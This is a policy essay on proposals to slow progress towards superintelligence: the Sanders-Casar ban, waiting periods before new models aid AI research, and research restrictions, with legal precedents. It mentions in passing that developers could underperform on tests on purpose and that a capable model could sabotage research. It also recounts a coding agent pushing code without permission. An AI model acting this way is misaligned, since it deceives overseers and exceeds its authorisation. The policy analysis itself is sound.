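The wording of the definition matters more in the Sanders and Casar bill than in an earlier Senate bill that also defines superintelligence. That bill, Senator Josh Hawley's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, includes long-term autonomous operation and superhuman cognitive performance in its definition, according to Congress Docket. It would mainly make developers give the Energy Department information about their systems before deployment, as MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025) explains. The department would analyse the information and make recommendations to Congress.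 A company that misunderstood the definition in a law like that might file an unnecessary report, whereas under the Sanders and Casar bill its executives might go to prison.

### Recognising the crime in time

Critics who call the ban vague have a good argument. No superintelligence exists, so engineers and courts have no example to compare a new model with. There is also no agreed test for whether a model could disempower humanity. Testing this directly would be too dangerous, so testers would have to infer it from smaller tasks. Even a careful company therefore can't tell where the line is, and prosecutors can't prove that a company has crossed it until the system exists, which may be too late if the sponsors are right about the danger.

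*The Problem with Defining an "AGI Ban" by Outcome*, by Katalina Hernandez, a lawyer by education, discusses how international bans would define artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually meaning AI about as capable as humans. She objects to definitions based on outcomes, such as whatever AI companies develop that could lead to human extinction. Under such a ban, she writes, "the rule cannot trigger until after the damage is done", and extinction would leave nobody to enforce it.

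The Sanders and Casar bill partly avoids this problem because it bans the capability to disempower humanity, which officials could in principle find before a system uses it. But the department would also have to supervise the destruction of any superintelligence built despite the ban, and that would work only if officials could still destroy a system capable of overthrowing the government.

Commentators disagree about whether the ban would cover today's models. Ganglani thinks nothing on the market meets the definition of superintelligence, and he objects to jailing researchers for "building something nobody can yet define". Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) argues that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits the bill would ban. The two may be referring to different clauses, because Reason's complaint fits the precursor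 characteristics better than the main definition.

The sponsors' press release gives Reason some support. In it, the sponsors say that AI models can create never-before-seen viruses and automate research to build smarter AI, and Casar promises to halt AI's capacity to develop biochemical weapons and to develop new AI in place of humans. He may well want the bill to cover some current models, in which case the dispute is about its scope. But a company's lawyers would need to know which models it covers. Ganglani points out that software that automatically searches for better training settings is already a weak form of self-improvement, and the phrase "modify its own functions" doesn't specify what would count as a crime.

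This is also a practical problem for the sponsors. American courts can strike down a criminal law that doesn't give people fair notice of what it forbids, and a company facing dissolution would challenge the law on that ground.

### Leaving the measurements to an agency

Supporters can reply that legislators often set a goal and let an agency work out the numbers. The Clean Air Act, for example, requires the Environmental Protection Agency to set limits on common pollutants, such as ozone, that protect public health with an adequate margin of safety. A Department of Artificial Intelligence could likewise choose the domains, the human comparison group and the passing scores, and revise them as tests improve.

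This is a good answer to the complaint that the statute has no test, but a weaker answer to whether an agency could find one. The Environmental Protection Agency had data on people who had breathed polluted air, and nobody has comparable data on superintelligence. The department would therefore have to set its limits far enough below the danger to allow for large errors. Punishing people for breaking those published limits would also be fairer than punishing them for misjudging the statute's definition.

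The department could also rely on proxies such as compute or capability tests. The sponsors' nuclear comparison supports this approach, because governments prevent the spread of nuclear weapons largely by controlling enriched uranium and plutonium, which inspectors can measure. Hernandez accepts the use of proxies in *Most "AGI ban" proposals define AGI by outcome*. She calls a hard limit on chips imperfect and possible to bypass, but "at least tractable", unlike a ban on extinction-risk AI. She also thinks the EU's AI Act has a workable definition of systemic risk, based on high-impact capabilities with reasonably foreseeable effects on health, safety, rights or society.

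If the department used proxies, however, most of the ban would work like one of the other levers. During the pause, inspectors would enforce a compute cap just below 10^25 FLOP, which would become less effective as algorithms improved. The frontier model in the earlier example took 5×10^26 FLOP, 50 times as much. Developers under the cap could match it in about 3.6 years if algorithms became three times more efficient each year, or 2.2 years if they became six times more efficient. After the pause, the department would run a permit system based on capability tests, and companies could deliberately underperform on those tests.

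The ban would still add to these measures. Under an ordinary permit system, officials could approve a more powerful model whenever its developer had enough evidence of safety, and industry would press them to do so. Under the bill, they could not approve a superintelligence unless Congress changed the law. The ban would also cover a company that built a superintelligence while staying under the compute cap. The bill also directs the government to seek international agreements against superintelligence, which would give American diplomats a stated aim.

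The proxies make a ban enforceable, but an agency would choose the limit that companies face, and two departments interpreting the same statute could stop development years apart.

### Who could lift a ban

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the 2023 pause letter, published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. Unlike the proposed pause, the prohibition would last until there was broad scientific consensus that developers could build superintelligence safely and controllably, and strong public support. The statement was a short public appeal and did not name anyone to certify that either condition had been met.

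A government could ask its national science academy or an international panel to judge whether there is a scientific consensus. Its members would first have to decide whose opinion counts. AI companies employ many of the people who understand frontier models best, and those people have a financial interest in the answer. The members would also have to decide how much disagreement a consensus allows. If 80% of researchers thought a method was safe and 20% expected it to kill everyone, most people would probably not want to go ahead, though 80% would count as a consensus on many other questions.

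Public support is also hard to measure, because poll results change with the wording of the question and the United States has no national referendum. A vote in Congress would be the obvious substitute, but Congress can already repeal any law it passes. Requiring one would therefore add little unless the law also required, for example, a supermajority or a second vote after an election. Americans would also be deciding for everyone else, since a superintelligence built in California could harm people anywhere.

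The statement mainly puts the burden of proof on developers, who have to persuade the doubters because the prohibition stays in force while experts disagree. Sanders and Casar's ban goes further and would continue even after the doubters had changed their minds.

### Why supporters want more than a slowdown

Casar repeated his call for a ban within hours of Amodei's November essay, according to Common Dreams (2026). Sanders compares the situation to racing towards a cliff, when the driver should brake instead of easing off the accelerator. Some of the bill's supporters work at the companies it would restrict. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said that superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong" and that "we shouldn't be playing such games".

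The sponsors also distrust voluntary promises. In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, they note that Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic each promised to stop or pause if their technology outran their safeguards, and claim that none has taken meaningful steps to keep its word. That is too harsh on OpenAI, which had already halted some training for two weeks, though the company itself decided when to stop and when to resume.

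Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project doubt that regulators could manage a slowdown model by model. They argue that nobody can reliably determine a model's future dangers, so case-by-case approval could let companies "continue dangerously but now with a stamp of approval". This is a strong objection to Amodei's plan, but it also counts against a ban that depends on officials recognising a dangerous model. It is a much better argument for a blunt limit on compute than for a ban of that kind.

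Amodei rejects a halt because he thinks that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the technology has great benefits, and that developers can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Marcus (2026), though a prominent critic of the industry, shares some of Amodei's doubts in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. He would support a new agency and perhaps a temporary pause, even one lasting years, but opposes a permanent ban by one country alone.

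Much of this disagreement depends on how long safety research will take. Suppose companies could build superintelligence in three years at full speed, or six at half speed. If researchers needed five years to learn how to control it, half speed would give them enough time. But some people expect the problem to take decades. If it took 20 years, half speed would leave researchers 14 years short. Amodei's approach makes sense in the first case, but in the second a slowdown would have to be so severe that, for companies, it would be almost the same as a ban.

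## A waiting period before a new model helps build the next

Under a waiting period, a company may build a more capable model, but for a fixed time its researchers may not use that model to develop even better ones. This is meant to slow recursive self-improvement while companies continue to train and sell models. Amodei made a waiting period the fourth of his principles for legislation in November 2026, and Anthropic adopted a short one of its own. The AI Futures Project had suggested a much longer one in August.

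### What each rule forbids

Amodei describes recursive self-improvement as a spectrum. At one end are routine tasks that AI has done at Anthropic for years, such as speeding up calculations on its chips and writing code to filter data. At the other end is full recursive self-improvement, which Amodei thinks no company should attempt. He proposes the waiting period as a limit somewhere between the two.

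Amodei proposes that developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities" to improve future frontier models. A qualified agency could make the wait substantially longer. Lifland (2026) quotes the main passage in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, a response for the AI Futures Project. Amodei compares the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor and wants it to give people time to study a new model before it helps build the next one, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

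Anthropic's wait is much shorter. The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that the company will not use a model that advances the frontier for research on more capable models during the first 14 days after training it. The rule exempts alignment, security and safety work. Amodei calls it an experiment and says Anthropic may lengthen the wait later. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports his view that even a short delay prevents a new model from immediately helping to build its successor.

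The AI Futures Project would bar models from conducting or assisting AI research until at least nine months after they finish training. Nine months is its best guess. It also considered a complete ban on AI help with research and a rule that would allow help only from models below a set score on a capability index. The group would ideally exempt testing, safety research and monitoring, but would drop the exemptions if they made the rule too complex or too easy to game.

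| | Amodei's proposed law | Anthropic's trial | AI Futures Project's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 60 to 90 days at first | 14 days | Nine months |
| Clock starts | End of training | End of training | End of training |
| Models covered | Frontier models with "significantly greater capabilities" | Anthropic's models that advance the frontier | All AI models |
| Forbidden use | Making future frontier models more capable | Research to make future models more capable | Any part in AI research |
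| Exempt | Other uses | Alignment, security and safety work | Perhaps testing, safety research and monitoring |

### How much a wait slows a company

Suppose a company takes 120 days to build each generation and can't begin without help from its newest model. A 14-day wait lengthens the cycle by about 12%, to 134 days, and a 90-day wait lengthens it by 75%, to 210 days. If automation cut the building time to 30 days, the 90-day wait would make the cycle 120 days, four times as long as it would be without the wait. The same wait therefore lengthens the cycle by a larger percentage for a company that builds models faster.

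During the wait, the company would keep working with its older models. Suppose each model lets it do research 20% faster than the previous one did, and the next generation would take 120 days to develop with the newest model. In a 90-day wait, the company would use the older model to complete work that would take 75 days with the newest one (90 divided by 1.2). It would then finish the remaining 45 days' worth with the newest model, so the whole generation would take 135 days, only 12.5% longer than without the wait.

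| Wait | 120-day build, newest model essential | 120-day build, older models usable | 30-day build, newest model essential | 30-day build, older models usable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 120 days | 120 days | 30 days | 30 days |
| 14 days | 134 | 122 | 44 | 32 |
| 60 days | 180 | 130 | 90 | 39 |
| 90 days | 210 | 135 | 120 | 44 |
| 270 days | 390 | 162 | 300 | 64 |

The columns for usable older models depend on the 20% figure. If each model doubled the speed of research, a 90-day wait would lengthen the 120-day cycle to 165 days.

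The delays are also modest in more detailed modelling. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the AI Futures Project's latest model of rapid AI progress. They found that a 60-day wait delays superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait delays it by 37. Both delays are longer than the wait itself because the company has to wait again after each new model, but they are still short because the best model already in use is only slightly worse than the new one. Amodei wrote in September that "an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk. Gould and Bostock conclude that his proposals, as they stand, would not delay superintelligence by that much.

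Lifland estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. A 14-day wait would delay them by about two weeks and four weeks, respectively. These are medians with wide uncertainty. For the longer wait, he generously assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement in a model. His results don't independently confirm Gould and Bostock's, since both come from the AI Futures Project's modelling. Lifland still supports the idea and wants the wait to be longer.

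The nine-month rule would delay progress more than the AI Futures Project's limits on how companies divide their compute. The project expects progress to be faster than under those limits at low levels of capability, and slower at high levels. While AI does little of the research, it hardly matters whether staff use this year's model or last year's, but once AI does most of it, using an older model slows the work considerably. The project prefers the rule's later delay, though it believes a well-run system based on risk assessments would do better still.

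The rule also gives people who doubt that AI can rapidly improve itself little reason to object. If they are right, new models don't help much with research, and a company loses little by using old ones. Customers would probably get a model before the company's own researchers could use it to build another, which would give the public longer to react. The rule would also postpone the time when a model is capable enough to sabotage research or train its successor to serve its own goals.

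### How much AI already contributes

The effect of a waiting period depends on how much AI contributes to research. The best outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, where it examined data on released and unreleased models, training compute and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees.

METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the estimate falls to 1.4 times when the analysis includes models from other companies.

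METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and tentatively attributes about 80% of it to AI. If that is right, Anthropic would still be progressing at about 1.2 times its earlier pace without AI's help. A complete ban on using AI in research would then have slowed the company by about 40% in October. A waiting period would have slowed it by less, because staff could still have used older models. Either measure could have a larger effect if AI takes over more of the work.

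For now, Anthropic's researchers use the models mainly as assistants. In informal polls, staff estimated that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR considered this very weak evidence. People answered with little effort, and a programmer who works faster may still have to wait for an experiment to finish. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and noted its finding that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own.

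Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. The Institute for Progress pointed out that Epoch AI's independent benchmarks showed no recent acceleration as of August. Both findings can be true, because Anthropic's fastest progress has been in models it hasn't released. Anyone setting the length of a wait would need data on those models, since public releases could make progress look slower than it is.

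The unreleased models also show how short a generation has become. METR learned of three, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. One finished training in July, one in August or September, and one in September or October. Under a 90-day wait, Anthropic could have used the July model for capability research by the end of October, but not the last of the three until December or January. Its researchers would usually have been one or two models behind. Under the 14-day rule, they would have had each model within about two weeks of it finishing training.

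### Waiting only after a threshold

A waiting period would apply to every new frontier model, even if AI-assisted research turned out to be harmless. The Institute for Progress calls the word "pacing" vague and proposes a conditional version. The government would first specify which kinds of automated research are likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. If a company passed a threshold, the government would encourage it to move staff and compute to other work. That work could include serving customers, making models safer, building scientific tools like AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, or helping society withstand the effects of AI.

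Progress could still be much faster than today under this plan. The institute mainly wants to avoid weekly or daily jumps like the one in hacking ability that came with Anthropic's Claude Mythos. It also hopes concrete thresholds would help people compromise. Someone who expects AI research to speed up enormously and someone who doubts it could agree on the same threshold, because the doubter would not expect any company to reach it.

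This is a sensible way to avoid unnecessary restrictions, but the institute's version is as vague as the others. The thresholds still don't exist, and the institute doesn't say whether the government should restrict research above a certain speed or research aimed at particular abilities. A threshold rule also requires people to agree that a company has passed the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that METR's Ajeya Cotra thinks Anthropic has since passed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its safety policy. A waiting period avoids this dispute because it starts without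 anyone having to show that research has become dangerous.

### What counts as helping

Amodei's proposal sets the length of the wait in days but doesn't define precisely which models must wait. A company could release a series of small upgrades, none "significantly" better than the last, and never trigger the wait. A regulator could prevent this by comparing each model with the best one that has completed its wait, using the same capability tests that a ceiling would need. The nine-month rule avoids the problem because it applies to every model, regardless of ability.

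All three rules need a definition of when training ends. Companies often continue training a model after they start using it. If each update restarts the waiting period, staff could lose access to an old model because someone fixed a minor fault. But if updates don't count, a company could take a year-old model, give it months of new reinforcement learning and use it immediately. A regulator could allow each model a small amount of further training, measured in FLOP, before the waiting period restarts.

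Defining what counts as assisting research is harder. A model that designs a training method clearly assists research, but staff also use models to find bugs, summarise papers and maintain the software that runs the chips. Lorica thinks METR's findings make it more urgent to decide what counts as AI-driven self-improvement. According to Freedom Bunker, Claude writes more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's systems, so a broad definition would cover much of the company's ordinary work. But a narrow one would let a new model do nearly everything except choose the experiments.

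The AI Futures Project thinks that, with some practice, auditors could learn to classify a model's activity. A simpler solution might be to bar capability researchers from using the new model until the wait is over. Nobody would then have to decide whether each request was research, but those researchers couldn't use the model for harmless tasks either.

This would not solve the problem of exempting safety work, because safety teams would keep their access and could pass useful findings to colleagues. But ending the exemption would hurt safety research. The Institute for Progress cites a test on an open problem in AI safety in which Anthropic's models improved performance by 97% in five to seven days, compared with 23% for two human researchers. The test covered one problem and two people, but it suggests that safety researchers might lose a lot if they had to wait for new models. Companies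 and regulators have the same difficulty separating safety from capability research when they divide up compute.

### How an outsider would notice a breach

Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic can check the 14-day rule, and that the company itself decides which work is exempt. The writer, who works with coding agents every day, compares the rule to a file of instructions for an agent. One of his agents ignored an instruction in capital letters and twice sent code to a shared server without permission. He concludes that written rules are only requests, and that people should rely on software that blocks the forbidden action.

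The criticism is fair for a voluntary trial. Customers can't tell when Anthropic finished training an unreleased model or what its researchers did with it the following week. The company could break its promise without anyone outside finding out, unless an employee spoke up.

His comparison also suggests how a legal version could work. The company could block capability researchers' accounts from using a new model until the wait ended, and an embedded evaluator could test the block. The evaluator could also check usage logs against the date training ended and read a sample of the exempt work. These checks would catch routine use of the model, but probably not a researcher who got a few good ideas from a colleague on the safety team.

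Evaluators would need enough access to do this. thezvi reports that companies have given evaluators less access than employees have, partly to protect trade secrets. The most important records for checking a waiting period are training dates, account permissions and usage logs. A company could show an evaluator most of these without revealing its best algorithms, so a waiting period should be easier to verify than a judgment about whether the model is safe. The logs of exempt safety work would be more sensitive.

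### The power to extend the wait

A voluntary wait slows only the company that adopts it. Freedom Bunker reports that Google has released four Gemini 4 models since mid-October. A Google employee said in September that the company was seeing early signs of recursive self-improvement. A two-week wait is a small sacrifice for Anthropic, but 90 days would be much harder to accept if Google could immediately use every new model to help build the next. This is a strong argument for a law that applies to everyone.

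Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, calls the agency that would administer such a law the plan's single point of failure. He complains that Amodei, who says a great deal about aligning AI, says nothing about how to align the officials who would control it. He also expects established companies, which can afford large legal teams, to write the rules in their favour.

The first complaint is somewhat unfair. Amodei wants the government to follow a well-defined process when it decides to block a model, so that officials can't act arbitrarily or in secret. But the discretion to lengthen the wait substantially is a large power. An agency that raised the wait from 90 days to two years would keep new models out of capability research for several generations, even though Congress hadn't voted for anything so severe. The agency could also shorten an extended wait when a favoured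 company was about to finish a model.

Congress could reduce these risks by capping the length of the wait and making it the same for every company. It could also make each extension expire after six months unless the agency published its reasons for renewing it. A uniform wait gives officials much less room for favouritism than separate decisions about each company's safety evidence.

Le Pogam's worry about established companies matters less here than it would for a licence to build AI. Amodei's wait applies only to frontier models, so a start-up training something less capable would not have to wait. The worry would matter more under the nine-month rule, which covers every model, because a start-up with no older models of its own would have to rent one from a competitor or do its research without AI.

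## Restrictions on what researchers may study or publish

A waiting period limits how much AI can help with research, but people can still find better training methods themselves, which gradually weaken any compute cap. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that limits on compute would probably become infeasible if a single consumer graphics chip were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model. For this reason, MIRI has proposed forbidding some AI research, while the AI Futures Project has proposed making nearly all of it public.

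### What the draft treaty forbids

Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is "controversial and normally a bad idea". Their draft treaty restricts only work that would "materially advance" towards superintelligence or make the treaty harder to verify.

| Restricted research | Why Scher and colleagues restrict it |
|---|---|
| Training methods that significantly raise the capability of general-purpose models, or dramatically cut the compute they need | Models could become dangerous without exceeding the compute limits |
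| Methods for training across scattered sites or avoiding the limits | Inspectors could no longer rely on watching large data centres |
| Better ways to manufacture AI chips | Someone could make chips that nobody tracks |
| Faster or more efficient AI chips | A hidden data centre would use less electricity |

The restrictions also cover approaches to AI other than machine learning, since some might need far fewer chips. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, climate modelling or drug discovery, would stay legal as long as it did not advance general abilities.

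A Research Controls division, with a representative from each member country, would sort restricted work into two categories. Researchers could continue "controlled" work if their government monitored it. Nobody could do, fund, supervise, teach or publish "prohibited" work. The division would revise the categories and answer researchers' questions about them. Urgent changes would follow the same thirty-day procedure as changes to the compute limits.

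Each country would need an agency to punish violations and give researchers a secure way to report accidental discoveries. American and Chinese officials would interview people who had worked on restricted topics and track where they were employed. They would also place auditors in high-risk organisations, including former AI companies. Whistleblowers could get asylum abroad. Inspectors could enter a suspected site within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year in each country. But the United States and China would both have to approve each inspection, so either could block a search of its own laboratories.

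Scher and colleagues think restrictions on research are feasible because few people can do frontier research. They estimate that the leading companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps hundreds are critical. Officials could interview all of them. But about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and millions more know the basics, so officials would have to rely mostly on tips to find a small group working on an unusual approach.

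### Publishing nearly everything

*AI 2040*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, presents Plan A, in which the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group's supplement, *ai 2040 transparency plan*, explains how publication would help. Companies would do frontier research in monitored data centres that automatically record their work. Anyone could request the code, the documentation and the AI systems' written reasoning. Outsiders could also buy computing time there to run experiments on the newest models. The model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) would stay sealed inside, along with some of the training data and settings.

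To prevent theft of the weights, the plan limits outgoing data to about one megabyte per second and posts online a copy of all data sent out. This works because ideas take up much less space than models. The code for a new training method might be 100 kilobytes and take a tenth of a second to send. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, would take almost 12 days even if a thief used the whole connection.

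As with published safety research, companies would have less reason to look for algorithms that their competitors could use immediately. The group's example is research into models that reason in a form humans can't read. Today a company may pursue this because it fears that a rival will. Under Plan A, it could see whether anyone else was trying and would gain no lasting advantage by trying itself. The plan does not depend on incentives alone, because the two governments would also limit algorithmic progress directly.

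Open research would also help secret projects. The group made rough guesses at how much algorithmic progress would leak under different arrangements, but admits its members are not security experts.

| Arrangement | Share of algorithmic progress leaked |
|---|---|
| Nearly all research is public | 67% |
| Researchers can leave the secure site, but auditors filter written reports | 47% |
| Researchers stay on the site and can't communicate with anyone outside | 14% |

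The group still prefers publication because it fears bad regulation more than covert projects. Outside experts could check a company's safety claims, and judges could see whether a regulator was treating one company unfairly. The group concedes that companies might avoid safety research that could embarrass them, and that the leading ones would probably oppose the plan. In *total research transparency would be nice*, a METR employee calls it "a very tall order" because companies would lose extremely valuable intellectual property and the United States would give up much of its lead over China. The companies could also sue for compensation. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property and that the government may have to pay if it discloses them.

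Publication may also do less to discourage research than the group hopes. Google published the transformer in 2017, and companies kept looking for better methods while most of the field shared its results. They could still profit from more chips, better data or a popular product. Plan A would therefore slow progress mainly by limiting it directly, and publication would mostly make that limit easier to check.

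### Three precedents

In July 1974 a group of American biologists asked their colleagues to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. Researchers generally complied. In February 1975 a conference at Asilomar, California, replaced the moratorium with voluntary safety guidelines. According to Scher and colleagues, the guidelines still prohibited especially dangerous experiments, such as cloning DNA from highly pathogenic organisms. The US government issued formal guidelines in 1976 and later relaxed them as scientists became less worried about the risks.

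The biologists at Asilomar could name the experiments they wanted to stop, and most of the people affected were academics. Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* credits Asilomar with keeping research from getting ahead of safety, but argues that commercial rivals rarely show the restraint that scientific rivals sometimes do. A similar moratorium among AI companies would probably require a law.

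The American pause on certain virus experiments was much harder to define. In October 2014 the government stopped new funding for work that could reasonably be expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more likely to spread between mammals through the air. Officials had to predict an experiment's result to decide whether the pause covered it. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) halted 21 projects and later exempted 10 of them. In 2016 the NIH decided that bat coronavirus experiments it was funding in Wuhan fell outside the definition, a decision critics still disputed years later. The government ended the pause in December 2017 and replaced it with case-by-case reviews.

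The draft treaty's main test has the same weakness, since officials would have to predict whether a training method will "significantly" raise capability. The treaty would also be harder to enforce than the virus pause, which worked by withholding federal money, because frontier AI companies pay for their own research.

Nuclear research is the closest precedent for permanent restrictions. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made information about designing and making nuclear weapons secret by default, even if a private citizen came up with it, until officials decided it was safe to release. Scher and colleagues model their Research Controls division on this system because American officials already routinely decide which nuclear information is secret.

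Secrecy did not stop the Soviet Union, helped by spies, from testing a nuclear bomb in 1949. Since then, the scarcity of bomb material, without which a leaked design is of little use, has been a bigger obstacle than secrecy for most would-be nuclear states. Minval Politika's *Foreign Affairs*, a Russian-language digest of an American essay, points out that nuclear materials are much easier to track than the components of AI, and that governments built nuclear weapons whereas private companies build most AI. By contrast with a bomb design, a leaked AI training method may require only chips that are already on the market.

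### Why ideas are hard to police

Researchers can develop many useful methods on very little hardware. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) examined 36 pretraining innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two large models. Half would still have been possible if developers had been limited to eight H100 chips each. The draft treaty would let people keep 16 without declaring them, so inspectors watching the chips could have missed the development of at least half of these methods.

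Half of the innovations may not account for half of the progress, since the two changes that Gundlach and colleagues found most important helped mainly in large training runs. Barnett also found that the compute needed for the more demanding innovations doubled each year. But a method that helps mainly at large scale can still be developed with little compute. The largest model in Google's 2017 transformer paper took about 2.3×10^19 operations to train, less than 1/400 of the level at which the draft treaty would begin monitoring.

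The transformer also shows how hard it is to separate harmless research from dangerous research. Its inventors tested it mainly on translation, so under the draft treaty they could have argued that they were working on a permitted application. Nobody knew that the same design would lead to general-purpose models. Similarly, if a hospital team found a way to train a model on a tenth of the usual number of scans, and the method also worked on text, the team might have made a restricted discovery by accident. The draft would then require the team to report the discovery and keep it secret.

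Good ideas are difficult to contain. A researcher can explain many training methods to a friend in a few minutes, or remember them when she changes jobs. California, where several frontier developers are based, generally refuses to enforce agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor. The AI Futures Project guesses that 14% of progress would leak even if researchers could not leave the site or contact anyone outside. This figure is speculative, but it suggests how severe the controls would have to be.

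Inspectors have a better chance of detecting research when somebody uses the results. Under the draft treaty, an unapproved method in the code of a monitored training run would be evidence of forbidden research. Similarly, under Plan A, a company could keep a discovery secret only until it used the method in a monitored data centre, where the system would record the code. Neither check would detect a model trained on a few undeclared chips.

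### What American law allows

Any American ban on publication would have to satisfy the First Amendment, and courts are especially hostile to orders that block publication in advance. In *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let judges shut down newspapers as a public nuisance, though it suggested that the government could block publication of troopships' sailing dates in wartime. In *New York Times v. United States* (1971), the court let newspapers print the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, because the government had not overcome the "heavy presumption" against such orders.

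In *United States v. The Progressive* (1979), the government won a temporary order stopping a magazine from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The judge granted the order because of the harm the article might cause. While the magazine was appealing, others published similar information, and the government dropped the case. Scher and colleagues note that the Supreme Court therefore never decided whether the nuclear secrecy rule is constitutional for information that private citizens develop.

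A ban on AI papers would be harder to defend. It would cover many more people than the nuclear rule and much information with peaceful uses, and the harm from any one paper would usually be remote. A ban on publishing code would raise the same problem. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a challenge to export limits on encryption software, a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. The court added that national security can justify some restrictions. A law that made it a crime to publish anything that might "materially advance" superintelligence would also be vulnerable because its wording is vague, and courts demand more precision when a law restricts speech.

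The government has more freedom to regulate experiments than publication. Training a model uses chips and electricity, and the Supreme Court has never clearly recognised a constitutional right to do research. A company could argue that running code is a form of expression, but a limit on large experiments would be much easier to defend than a ban on describing the results. The government can also refuse to fund research and can require secrecy from people who agree to it in return for access to classified work.

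The government could also restrict research through export law. In June 2026 it forced Anthropic to withdraw two models by placing an export control on them, according to The Straits Times' *CIA boss compares cutting-edge AI to nuclear weapons*. Export rules can treat a conversation as an export if someone at an American company shares controlled technology with a foreign colleague, even in the same office. The government could in principle add training methods to the list of controlled technologies, which would seriously disrupt companies with many foreign researchers. But the rules generally exempt published research, so a company might avoid them by publishing its method, which would defeat the purpose of a ban.

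### Whether a list would cure the vagueness

Critics can fairly call the draft's main test vague. The text covers methods that "dramatically" reduce the compute needed, but according to the commentary, the ban would have to cover all research that might make training more efficient. The difference matters because progress often comes in small steps. If each new method reduced the compute needed by 5%, none would look dramatic, but 22 of them together would reduce it by about two-thirds. The text also refers to training methods, while the commentary includes better ways of running a finished model. The same project could therefore be banned under the commentary but allowed under the text.

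Supporters can answer that the Research Controls division would turn the general test into specific rules. It could publish a short list of forbidden methods, revise it every few months, and tell researchers in advance whether a project would be legal. The IRS gives taxpayers binding rulings on planned transactions. The division could issue similar rulings on AI projects within 30 days, and a ruling could protect a researcher from prosecution if she had described her project honestly.

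The workload seems manageable. If one in ten of the 70,000 conference attendees asked one question a year, the division would receive about 28 each working day. A few dozen specialists could probably answer them, though the division would compete with AI companies to hire those specialists.

However, researchers might not want to ask the technical body whether they can pursue an idea. Under the draft treaty, the body must pass everything it receives, unfiltered, to both the United States and China, so an American company that asked about a promising idea would be giving that idea to the Chinese government. National agencies could answer the questions instead, but then each government might interpret the list generously for its own companies.

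A list also can't include methods that haven't been invented yet, so a new technique would be legal until officials learned about it and added it. By then, its inventors might have told others. If the treaty kept a general ban to cover new methods, researchers would again have to guess what the ban prohibited. The list could also help people who wanted to cheat, since it would presumably name the methods officials thought most powerful.

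These problems are much smaller for chips. Few companies can design or manufacture advanced AI chips, new products are hard to hide, and officials can set limits on their speed and energy use. A list could also name known methods for training across scattered sites, and inspectors could look for them in code and network traffic. Vagueness is therefore a much weaker objection to these restrictions than to the ban on better training methods, because even a good list of those methods would leave small experiments largely unpoliced.

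Officials could regulate large experiments on training methods more easily than ideas about them. A paper by Geoffrey Hinton, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki, Anthropic's Jack Clark and others proposes monitoring high-stakes experiments, with the power to stop them, according to InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026). Someone would have to define "high-stakes", but a rule could start with every experiment above a stated number of FLOP and add a few named types of work. Researchers would remain free to think, talk and publish. The rule would probably slow the innovations that need the most compute, but not the many that people can develop on a handful of chips.

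## Pauses and permits that depend on safety evidence

Rules on research require officials to judge ideas before anyone has tried them. A pause that depends on safety evidence instead stops work a company is already doing until someone is satisfied that it can safely continue. OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their work on these terms in 2026, though no law required it.

### What the companies stopped

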